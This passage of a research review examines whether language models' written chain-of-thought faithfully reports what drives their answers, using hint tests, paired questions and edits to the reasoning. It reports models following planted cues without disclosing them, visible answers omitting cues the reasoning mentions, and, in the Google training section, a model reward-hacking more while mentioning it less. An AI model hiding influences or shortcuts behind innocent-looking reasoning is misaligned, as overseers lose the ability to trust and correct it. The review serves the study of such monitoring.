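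Reasoning can show the steps accurately and still be false about where they came from. In one of METR's made-up examples, the model is given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". It writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. The reasoning includes all the arithmetic but attributes it to an invented dream instead of the clue. METR counts this as faithful under a relaxed standard, which requires either the main steps or an acknowledgement of the clue, and unfaithful under a strict one, which requires the acknowledgement. The relaxed standard may be enough for someone checking a calculation, but someone who wants to know why a comment received its label also needs to know the source.

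The reply also assumes that the words have their ordinary meanings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect this mainly because models first learn to imitate human text. Later training for correct answers could make the reasoning harder to read if developers greatly increase it. Sheffield and colleagues therefore treat the amount of hidden computation and the legibility of the text as separate questions. Their measure of hidden computation counts written tokens as a break in the hidden chain even if training has made the text illegible in practice.

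Other designs could carry out a long computation without writing any of it in the reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that if a network passes its activations from each token to the next, the longest hidden chain of operations can grow with the length of the text.

For models that need the text, the reply works best for labels such as a grade on a mathematical proof, but it gives little reason to trust the reasoning behind the label on a one-line insult.

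### Rationalization and computation

Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, distinguish CoT-as-rationalisation from CoT-as-computation. In rationalisation, the model has already determined its answer and the text has no causal effect on it. In computation, the model uses the text to reach the answer.

They looked for both in a labelling task in which the model Qwen3-4B judged whether playlist requests to a music assistant broke a policy on harm or hate. They inserted flawed steps halfway through the model's reasoning. They called a case hard if this made the model's performance much worse, and easy if the model still performed well. They also compared the activations at each step with a "safety direction", the average activations on unsafe requests minus the average on safe ones. The flawed steps shifted the activations along this direction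 for several further steps in hard cases, but the shift was smaller and soon faded in easy ones.

The same model therefore seems to use its reasoning in some cases and ignore it in others, even when doing the same kind of labelling. This result is less independent than it looks, because Li, Damianou and colleagues had sorted the cases by whether the flawed steps affected the output, so some lasting internal change in the hard cases was to be expected. They also acknowledge that their sorting does not show that the model relies only on its text, or that the text includes all the relevant computation.

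One piece of reasoning can be partly computation and partly rationalization. Turpin and his collaborators biased models towards particular wrong answers and read the resulting explanations. In many cases, the model reasoned normally for most of the text, then made the decisive mistake or added a convenient caveat near the end. The earlier steps may have been real work on the question, but the ending supported the answer the bias favoured. In the moderator case, too, the text both produces the label and rationalizes it.

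### The thesis that chain of thought is not explainability

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model. They are responding to the common practice of presenting chain of thought as a way to make systems interpretable. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 24.4% both built on the technique and made this claim. In high-stakes fields, 16 of 42 papers on medicine and 17 of 27 on autonomous vehicles made it. When they classified 100 of the papers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 83.

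Under their definition, reasoning is faithful if it is sound, the answer depends on it, and it discloses all the relevant causes of the answer, though not every internal operation. In their example, a right triangle has sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm. If the prompt contains a false hint that the sides add up to 32, and the model copies that total without mentioning the hint, its reasoning is unfaithful.

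The requirement of soundness is questionable. If a model makes a logical error and accurately reports the steps that led to it, its reasoning would be unfaithful by this definition but faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's. Anyone investigating a wrong label would want that report, so it seems better to judge soundness separately from faithfulness.

Barez and colleagues attribute the difference between a model's written reasoning and its computation to the design of the transformer. A network can follow several routes to an answer at once, while its text presents a single sequence of steps. To find the square root of 144, for example, it might recall that 12 × 12 = 144, carry out a calculation and match the question to similar ones from training. Deleting the description of one route from the text may not change the answer, because the other routes can still produce 12.

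Some of the evidence Barez and colleagues cite is more relevant to reasoned labels than the rest. Researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59 found that it combined a rough estimate of the sum with other calculations. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digits and carrying. It gave that explanation after answering, so the example shows inaccurate self-report but does not test reasoning written before an answer. Silent corrections, which other researchers have documented, are better evidence. In a hypothetical example from Barez and colleagues, a model writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next calculation without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would therefore not lead to the model's answer.

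Barez and colleagues also compare models with people, who often give plausible but inaccurate reasons for their own choices. The comparison draws on work by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), but Barez and colleagues say they are not claiming that models think like humans.

The paper's title is stronger than its conclusion. Barez and colleagues accept that the text may be part of the computation on complex tasks, and they discuss the view that faithfulness must be judged separately for each task. They mainly recommend against treating reasoning as a sufficient explanation without checks, such as changing individual steps or activations to see whether the answer changes. They add that passing such a check would show that the reasoning affected the answer, but not that it disclosed everything else that did. Zaman and Srivastava dispute part of the evidence, because tests that look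 for a mention of a hint can mistake incomplete reasoning for false reasoning. Their objection weakens the claim that most reasoning is unfaithful, but checks are still needed because an incomplete account can omit the influence that decided the label.

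## Does the reasoning mention what changed the label?

A reader cannot tell from the reasoning alone whether it omits something that influenced the label. So researchers add a hint that favours one answer, see whether the label changes to that answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. According to Zaman and Srivastava, most claims that written reasoning is unfaithful rest on this hint test.

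### How the hint test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on multiple-choice questions with four options:

1. The model reasons about a question and answers it with no cue.
2. The software picks one of the three wrong options at random, say C, and adds a cue for it, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. The model answers again. The case counts only if the label has changed and is now C.
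4. A classifier, which can be a keyword search or another language model, decides whether the reasoning from the second run acknowledges the cue.

Suppose a model answers 500 questions. On 25 it had already chosen the option the cue favours, so the cue cannot move it there. On the other 475, it keeps its label 340 times, switches to the cued option 120 times and switches to another option 15 times. If the reasoning acknowledges the cue in 45 of the 120 switches to the cued option, the rate is 45/120, or 37.5%. The remaining 380 questions are excluded because nothing shows that the cue affected their labels.

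Some of the 120 labels may have changed by chance. If 10 of them would have switched to the cued option in a rerun without the cue, the reasoning in those cases had no influence from the cue to mention. Excluding them raises the rate to 45/110, or about 41%. Young turned off random sampling to limit this problem, but any change to a prompt can still change the label when two options are nearly tied.

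A forum operator could run the same test by adding a line that describes the commenter as a moderator. If the label changes from harmful to harmless but the reasoning covers only the comment's wording, the reasoning has left out what changed the label.

### The first results

Turpin and his collaborators introduced the test in 2023. Their cues included patterns in the position of the correct answer and suggestions from supposed experts. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, the cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention the cues in their explanations.

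Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with reasoning models and six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not seem to explain the omissions.

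A model can acknowledge some kinds of cues far more often than others. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Twelve open-weight models and two classifiers

Young's own study covered 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. They answered 498 questions, 300 from a broad academic test called MMLU and 198 from a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond. The cues moved 10,276 labels. (A further cue, which only reordered the options, moved 186 more, and Young left these out of the main comparison.)

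Young classified the reasoning in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue to reach its answer, and a mention alone did not count. In the second, a keyword search counted any matching phrase as an acknowledgement, and a panel of three models judged the remaining cases.

| Cue | Labels moved | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
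|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The choice of classifier affects how cues rank by acknowledgement rate, as well as the rates themselves. Models acknowledged the professor's opinion less than almost any other cue according to the Sonnet judge, but more than any other according to the keywords and panel. This is probably because models often wrote that a professor favoured C and then argued for C on other grounds. A keyword search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a judge that checks whether the model relied on the cue may not.

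The rates measured with the Sonnet judge ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size did not predict the rate. Two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

In the earlier study by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39%. In Young's study, it was 74.8% by the Sonnet judge and 94.8% by the keywords and panel. Young suggests that his more explicit cues, his looser criterion and possible updates to the model explain the gap between 39% and 74.8%. For example, his cue about the stolen answer key included an instruction to use the information. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model.

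A classifier can also give a reasonable total while being poor at identifying individual cases. Zaman and Srivastava compared the labels from their judge, a language model, with their own reading of the same texts. The judge's labels matched theirs 80% of the time, but its precision was 36% and its recall was 31%. These figures would fit a sample of 100 chains of thought in which 16 mention the hint and the judge flags 14, only 5 of them correctly. The total of 14 is close to 16, but precision is 5/14 and recall is 5/16. The labels still match on 80 texts because the judge correctly leaves 75 unflagged.

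### The reasoning and the visible answer

Many users read only the visible answer in a reasoning model's output and skip the chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both parts for keywords related to the cue, in 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint:

| | Answer mentions the cue | Answer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the cue | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
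| Reasoning leaves it out | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

The reasoning therefore mentioned the cue in nearly 88% of cases, and the visible answer mentioned it in about 33%. An earlier count in *Lie to Me*, averaged over the models, gave 87.5% and 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, keywords appeared in 93% of the chains of thought and in none of the 819 visible answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, they appeared in 99.3% of the chains of thought and 79.9% of the visible answers.

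In *Lie to Me*, Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. The companion paper suggests that it could be a by-product of training that rewards only the final answer, without any intention to deceive. The gap could also come from the prompt, which told the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask them to justify it. A short answer might therefore leave out every reason, including the cue. The evidence of suppression would be stronger if the gap remained among visible answers that gave some other reason for the choice.

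The keyword lists are also loose. They include "expert", "source", "pattern" and "sequence", and a model could easily write "sequence" when answering a biology question without referring to any cue. Chains of thought often run to thousands of tokens, which makes such accidental matches more likely. But a keyword search also misses paraphrases, so the true gap could be smaller or larger. Either way, the visible explanation next to a label often omits a cue that the reasoning mentions.

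### Cues inside retrieved documents

All these cues were in the question. A labelling system may also look things up, such as a user's earlier posts, before it judges a comment. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACE-Eval, a test of whether a cue's location matters.

FACE-Eval has 5,000 prompts with a cue and 100 without one. Each prompt contains a question with no single right answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue indicates which side the user prefers, either in a plain summary or through raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer the preference. The cue appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call (a lookup in an outside source), with identical wording in both places.

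In this test, the reasoning has to state a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference, and mentioning the cue is not enough. If F is the share of answers that take the user's side, and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision, then F × (1 − V) is the share of all answers that take the user's side without stating it. With F = 0.5 and V = 0.6, that share is 0.2. If a new prompt raised F to 0.8 and V to 0.7, it would rise to 0.24, even though someone looking only at V might conclude that the model had become more open.

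In all 15 open-weight models that Gema and colleagues tested, V was higher when the cue was in the user's message than when it came from a tool, and higher for summaries than for raw material. The difference between the two locations ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Misunderstanding probably explains little of this, because when 11 of the models were shown the cue by itself, each identified the user's side correctly more than 80% of the time.

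Instructions did not reliably help. Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between locations in seven of the 15 models. In Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mostly because the model mentioned cues in the user's message less often. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07.

The test requires less evidence than Young's that the cue caused the answer. Depending on the condition, between 43% and 58% of answers agreed with the user. Because there were only two sides to choose from, some would have agreed without the cue. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue.

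They also scored everything with two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. The second judge gave a higher V for every model but reproduced the main differences between conditions, so comparisons within a study seem more reliable than its absolute rates. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a deliberately conservative rubric for FACE-Eval, under which the judge must answer "not verbalized" whenever it is uncertain.

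### Is an omitted hint only incompleteness?

Zaman and Srivastava accept that models often leave hints out of their reasoning. They tested three small models with three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, and black squares that marked the favoured option. In every combination of model, hint and question set, at least 80% of the labels that changed came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. They object that this may show only that the reasoning is incomplete.

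They reason that if a model omits a hint merely because it has to be selective, it should mention the hint in some other runs on the same prompt. If it cannot report the hint at all, extra runs should not help. They therefore drew 128 runs per question and calculated a measure called faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k runs mentions the hint. If n runs moved to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, then

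faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose 40 runs moved to the hinted answer and 4 of them mention the hint. With k = 1, the measure is 0.10. With k = 16, it is 1 − C(36, 16)/C(40, 16), or about 0.88.

When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B came close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Extra runs hardly raised the measure for any of the three models when the hint was the metadata or the black squares. Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved with all three hints, most with the professor's opinion. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor's opinion is incompleteness.

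The increase is weak evidence for this. As the example shows, a model that omits the hint in 90% of its runs can still score 0.88, because the measure rises with k whenever any run mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that faithful@k may pick out lucky runs, but reply that luck would not make the curves differ so much between hints. A lower starting rate could produce a much flatter curve, though, since faithful@16 is just 0.16 if only 1 run in 100 mentions the hint. A user normally sees only one run, so the rate at k = 1 is the relevant one for interpreting its explanation.

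Their causal experiment provides stronger evidence. It separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the reasoning. Suppose a model gives the hinted option a probability of 0.10 when it has no hint and its original reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.25. Leaving out the hint but inserting the reasoning the model wrote with the hint present raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30.

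In the three small models, reasoning that never mentioned the professor still had an indirect effect on every set of questions. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata, which states the answer, and the indirect effect for the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava infer that the reasoning was closer to after-the-fact justification with the metadata and to real computation with the squares.

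The objection therefore shows that the reasoning may have affected the label even if it doesn't mention the hint. It is less useful to a reader who wants to know why a comment received one label and not another. In the hint test, the omitted hint is by design what changed the label, so a summary could not reasonably leave it out as a minor detail.

### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

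Planted cues are artificial, and a model might respond to them differently than to the influences in ordinary prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* avoids this problem by using paired questions with no planted cue, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?"

The 2026 version of the study has 4,834 such pairs, and each model answered every question ten times. Suppose a model correctly answers Yes to one question in nine of ten runs, but correctly answers No to the reversed question in only three. The difference in accuracy is 60 percentage points, above the required 50. The pair counts as unfaithful if the model also leans towards Yes by at least five points across all questions of that type. That lean may be the influence that the reasoning does not mention.

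One pair of questions given to Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When the model was asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and answered No in 198 of 200 runs. When it was asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered No in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those 126 runs, it argued that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents.

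| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

The newest models in the study are Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, both from 2025, so its rates do not cover the leading models of late 2026. The study also excludes OpenAI's reasoning models, because OpenAI does not publish their reasoning. More thinking did not always help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose to 0.25% when it could use up to 64,000 tokens, partly because it invented reasons to answer questions it had declined with the smaller allowance.

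These rates are far below those in the first version of the study, which gave 16.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the overall drop to better filtering of ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous. Nine of the 16 model settings have rates below 2%, so this ambiguity could account for a good part of those rates.

The choice of classifier matters much less here than in the hint test, because the classifier only has to decide whether an answer is Yes or No. When Arcuschin and colleagues rescored three models' responses with a stronger classifier, the two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of responses, and no model's rate changed by more than 0.1 percentage points.

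The incompleteness objection is also weaker. If the argument about hemispheres had determined the answer about the river, it should have produced a Yes for the salt flat. Another innocent explanation, though, is that a change of wording leads the model to recall different facts. In the typical model with enough cases to analyse, 52% of unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts without a switch of argument, such as two release dates for the same film. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect motivated selection because the errors tend to support the favoured answer. Only 18% of the pairs showed a switch of argument with consistent facts, which differences in recall cannot explain.

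Even with a rate of 0.04%, the reasoning for the other 99.96% of pairs may be unfaithful. A model that answers both questions correctly might still misreport how it did so, and this test would not detect it. The rate is also a share of all pairs, while the hint test counts only labels that a known influence has changed. Arcuschin and colleagues expect unfaithfulness to be harder to detect in subjective judgements, which include many harmfulness labels, because there may be valid arguments on both sides.

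### Training that changes what the reasoning mentions

The rewards used in training also affect how often reasoning mentions an influence. Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting hints earned reward. According to Young, the models learned to use the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

A training run at Google shows how training that acts directly on the written reasoning can make matters worse. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google estimated the effect of such training by measuring how often the model took shortcuts in an existing small run that was not part of any production model. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended.

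During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start and 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 out of 1,000 to about 459 out of 1,260.

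Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Similarly, Baker and colleagues earlier found that their models kept misbehaving but learned to write innocent-looking reasoning.

Training can also make models more likely to disclose what influenced their answers. In a 2025 study, Turpin and collaborators trained models to say when they were exploiting a flaw in the reward, and Arcuschin and colleagues report that undetected cases fell from 88% to 6%. Zaman and Srivastava doubt how far this generalises, because the test cases closely resembled the training cases. They would prefer training that encourages models to reveal influences that arise in ordinary use, since a model can learn to mention planted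 hints without becoming more open about anything else.

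## Does the label depend on the written reasoning?

In the hint test, researchers change the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions the change. In other experiments, they leave the prompt alone and change the reasoning, to see whether the label changes too. Lanham and colleagues introduced most of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2023). They used a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight collections of multiple-choice questions, ranging from primary-school science to algebra. The model wrote 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each, and chose an option after each one.

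### Five ways to change the text

Suppose a shop has 4 boxes of 12 pens and 9 loose pens, and a question asks for the total, with options A (47), B (57) and C (67). The model writes "4 × 12 = 48. Adding the loose pens, 48 + 9 = 57" and answers B. A tester can change the reasoning in five ways:

| Change | What the model now has as its reasoning |
|---|---|
| Remove it | Nothing |
| Cut it short | "4 × 12 = 48." |
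| Insert a mistake | "4 × 12 = 58.", from which the model continues |
| Paraphrase it | "Four dozen pens make 48.", from which the model continues |
| Replace it with filler | A row of dots |

One test is to remove the reasoning and have the model give a label directly. If the label changes, the reasoning affected it, unless the change is due to chance. If the label stays the same, the model did not need the reasoning for that question, but may still have used it when it was there. Lanham and colleagues found that removing the reasoning changed fewer than 10% of labels on the three easiest collections they tested, and more than 60% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

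Cutting the reasoning short shows when the label stops changing. If the model already gives its final label after the first sentence, the rest of the text did not change the answer. If it gives a different label, the result is harder to interpret, because a model that has only "4 × 12 = 48" might pick option A, 47, just because it is the closest to 48. Lanham and colleagues summarised their results with an area, which is roughly the share of labels that differ from the final one, averaged over all cutting points. It was 0.44 for AQuA, 0.26 for the logic test LogiQA and 0.02 for the easiest science questions. The area was not closely related to how much reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning changed many labels but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

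Planting a mistake in the written reasoning tests whether the label depends on what the text says. If the label changes, the model probably used the altered step. An unchanged label has several possible explanations, which the next subsection distinguishes. Lanham and colleagues had another model write the mistakes, and estimated that at least 80% of them were plausible. When ranked by how often the label changed, the collections were in almost the same order as when the reasoning was cut short.

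Paraphrasing the reasoning changes its words but keeps its meaning. If the label stays the same, the model probably did not depend on details of wording that a human reader would miss. Paraphrasing hardly changed accuracy in the 2023 tests. If the label changes, the wording may have carried information, or the paraphrase may have been poor. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, found that their automatic paraphrases changed answers twice as often as planted mistakes did, so they treated paraphrasing as another way of corrupting the text.

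Filler gives the model extra forward passes but no written steps. If filler improves the label as much as reasoning does, the benefit comes from the extra computation rather than the visible steps. Wei and colleagues found no gain from rows of dots, and Lanham and colleagues later found none from filler of any length.

Some newer models do gain from filler. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler raised the accuracy of Qwen 3 480B from 43% to 47% on questions about a letter's position in a word, but did not help it with addition. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that the effect on Qwen3-235B depended on the task and the kind of filler. In one set-up, Fibonacci numbers raised its accuracy on multiplication by 1.5 percentage points, while animal or colour names reduced it to almost zero. No filler matched ordinary written reasoning. The visible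 steps therefore still seem to account for most of the benefit, but a model may also do useful computation while processing filler.

### Error propagation, bypass and self-correction

Suppose the tester changes "4 × 12 = 48" to "4 × 12 = 58" and lets the model continue. If the model writes "58 + 9 = 67" and answers C, the error has propagated. If it writes "adding the loose pens gives 57" and answers B without comment, it has bypassed the error. If it writes "wait, 4 × 12 is 48, so the total is 57" and answers B, it has corrected the error.

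Propagation shows that the label depended on the altered step. Bypass shows that the model could reach 57 another way, at least once the step was wrong. In self-correction, the label does not reflect the mistake, but the model may still have used its written reasoning to work out the right answer.

Jia and Mu counted these outcomes in 21,238 continuations by Gemma 2 9B, planting each error a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the reasoning. They then repeated the experiment on two other models. The figures below are the shares of continuations in which the error propagated:

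| Model | School mathematics | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Errors propagated more on the collections where Gemma was less accurate. Its accuracy on the original questions was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three collections, and errors propagated more with Llama on each. Early errors also propagated more often than late ones. Across the three collections with Gemma, 33.5% of errors a quarter of the way through the reasoning propagated, compared with 22.5% of those three quarters of the way through.

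The kind of error could explain part of this pattern, because the school mathematics problems had altered numbers or operators, while the other collections had false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. Jia and Mu therefore tried false statements on school mathematics, and only 6.5% propagated. When they altered numbers in the multi-step arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard, 64.5% propagated. They attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. The second figure probably understates the effect of the kind of error where it matters most, since only 18.6% of false statements propagated on those same arithmetic problems.

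The boundary between bypass and self-correction is much less reliable than the propagation rate. A language model sorted the continuations, and among those where the error had not propagated, the share it labelled bypass ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions. Two people who read 500 continuations agreed in every case on whether the error had propagated. They also found that some apparent propagation on BIG-Bench Hard came from answers the software had scored wrongly. In a random sample, they found propagation rates of 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and zero on school mathematics. The collections rank in the same order as under the software's scoring, but the differences are smaller.

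A question can be difficult because it requires a long calculation or because the model can't recall a fact. Within MMLU, propagation ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on a subject called global facts, where most questions need little reasoning if the model can recall the fact. Resck and colleagues tested whether missing facts make models depend more on their written reasoning by asking four small models the same questions in eight languages. Models are trained on far less text in Yoruba than in English, so they can recall fewer facts in Yoruba. On knowledge questions, replacing one word of the reasoning with its opposite shifted the probability of the model's answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba.

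The difference between languages was smaller when the answer had to be worked out rather than recalled. Among questions with a valid answer in both languages, the altered word changed the answer only in Yoruba for 80 knowledge questions and only in English for 9. For mathematics and logic questions, the counts were 73 and 40. Resck and colleagues conclude that models rely on their reasoning when they cannot recall the answer. But only 35% of the Yoruba outputs were valid, against 97% of the English ones, so the Yoruba results come from an unusual subset. The pattern also did not appear when the reasoning was cut short.

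### Soft reasoning and distilled models

Most everyday labelling resembles commonsense judgement more than arithmetic. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied such "soft reasoning" with five multiple-choice datasets, most of them chosen because written reasoning had improved accuracy little or not at all. They compared the labels models gave before any reasoning with the labels they gave after it. They tested three instruction-tuned chat models, two reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and three distilled models trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

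The distilled models changed their label after reasoning in 65% of cases, the chat models in 25% and the reasoning models in 24%. The chat models often ended up about as accurate as the distilled ones, so the distilled models seem to have needed the written reasoning to reach answers that the chat models could give immediately. Label changes by the reasoning models corrected a mistake more often than changes by the chat models did.

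A model might consider another option while reasoning and then return to its first choice, so comparing only its first and last labels could miss the change. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore made the model answer after every reasoning step and recorded the probability of the option it finally chose. This probability mostly stayed flat in chat models, except on hard science questions. In distilled models it rose, often sharply at the very end, which they take as a sign that the whole chain was necessary. A simpler explanation for a late rise is that models usually state their answer in the last sentences, as Lanham and colleagues noted, which would raise the probability however the model had reached the answer.

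They also combined this measurement with the hint test. In some distilled models, the probability of the hinted option rose as the model wrote reasoning that never mentioned the hint. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the probability was high from the start even when the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Whether the answer depends on the reasoning therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning is faithful, and tests that change the text measure only dependence.

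Both this study and Jia and Mu's included the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Distilled models often changed their label after reasoning, but errors planted in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning seldom propagated. The questions differed, but the results are compatible if the model uses its reasoning and also corrects mistakes in it. A low propagation rate is therefore poor evidence that a model's label doesn't depend on its written reasoning.

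### Checking for a predicted answer

When an edit to the written reasoning changes the label, the model may have used the new content, or the edit may have disrupted the model's reasoning. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, distinguish these cases by predicting which answer the edit should produce if the model uses it. Their prompts list facts about invented names, and each question needs two to six lookups. For example, the facts might be that Dax's brother is Wug, Wug's teacher is Blick and Zib's teacher is Tove. Asked for the teacher of Dax's brother, the model writes "Step 1: Wug" and answers Blick. If a tester changes Wug to Zib in that step, the answer should become Tove. Under this flip-to-target criterion, only a change to Tove counts as evidence that the model used the step.

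They made the change in two ways: by editing the text, and by activation patching, which leaves the text unchanged. For the patching, they altered a fact in the prompt so that the model itself wrote "Zib" in a second run, and recorded the activations at that word. They then inserted those activations into one layer of the original run, at the word "Wug".

With Qwen3-4B, editing the text of a step produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, and patching the activations did so in 76.9%. Inserting the same activations at a random position produced it in only about 11%, so the effect depended on the step itself. On the same steps, 111 answers flipped only with the text edit and 14 only with the patch. The difference was 20.2 percentage points on questions with two lookups and 6.6 points on questions with six.

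Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the label depends on the stated steps. Patching could also understate it, because the patch changes the activations only from one layer upwards, and later tokens can still pick up the original name from the layers below. Even the lower figure is high, and on this task the content of most of the steps that Qwen3-4B wrote affected its answer.

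Results differed for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, where patching produced the predicted answer in 68.4% of cases with two lookups but only 29.7% with six. This seems to contradict the finding that models depend more on their reasoning when a task is hard for them. Some of the drop may come from the criterion, since a weak model can use the altered step and then make a mistake in a later lookup. But the text-editing score was 9 to 19 points higher throughout, so later mistakes probably don't explain all of it. Difficulty may increase a model's dependence on its text only while the model can still carry out the steps.

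### Ignoring a mistake can be good judgement

A model that reads "4 × 12 = 58" in its reasoning and still gives the correct answer, 57, has done what a careful person would do, since the question is still in the prompt and the multiplication is easy to check. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats recovery from planted errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" as a skill to measure. If a tester counts this recovery as post-hoc reasoning, models that are better at spotting mistakes will look less dependent on their written reasoning.

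*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a mechanistic study from Brown University, shows that this can distort the results. The researchers had the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers. They prepared 256 chains of thought in an identical format, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". In one test, they changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641, which the altered step implies, or the original 541. Across all tested steps, the model gave the result implied by the change 39.3% of the time. Even at the end, where it only had to copy the sum, it followed the altered number about half the time.

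They then let the model continue freely and sorted 60 of the results by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In another 13.3%, it reasoned with the error but gave the correct answer. In the remaining 10%, it invented a step that made the error harmless, such as turning "252 + 500" into "252 + 500 − 325" to reach the sum of 252 and 175. Kang and colleagues count the last two groups as justification, because the model seems to have adjusted its text to fit an answer it already had. They add that the open corrections are ambiguous, since a model that already had the answer could also have detected the error by comparing the text with that answer.

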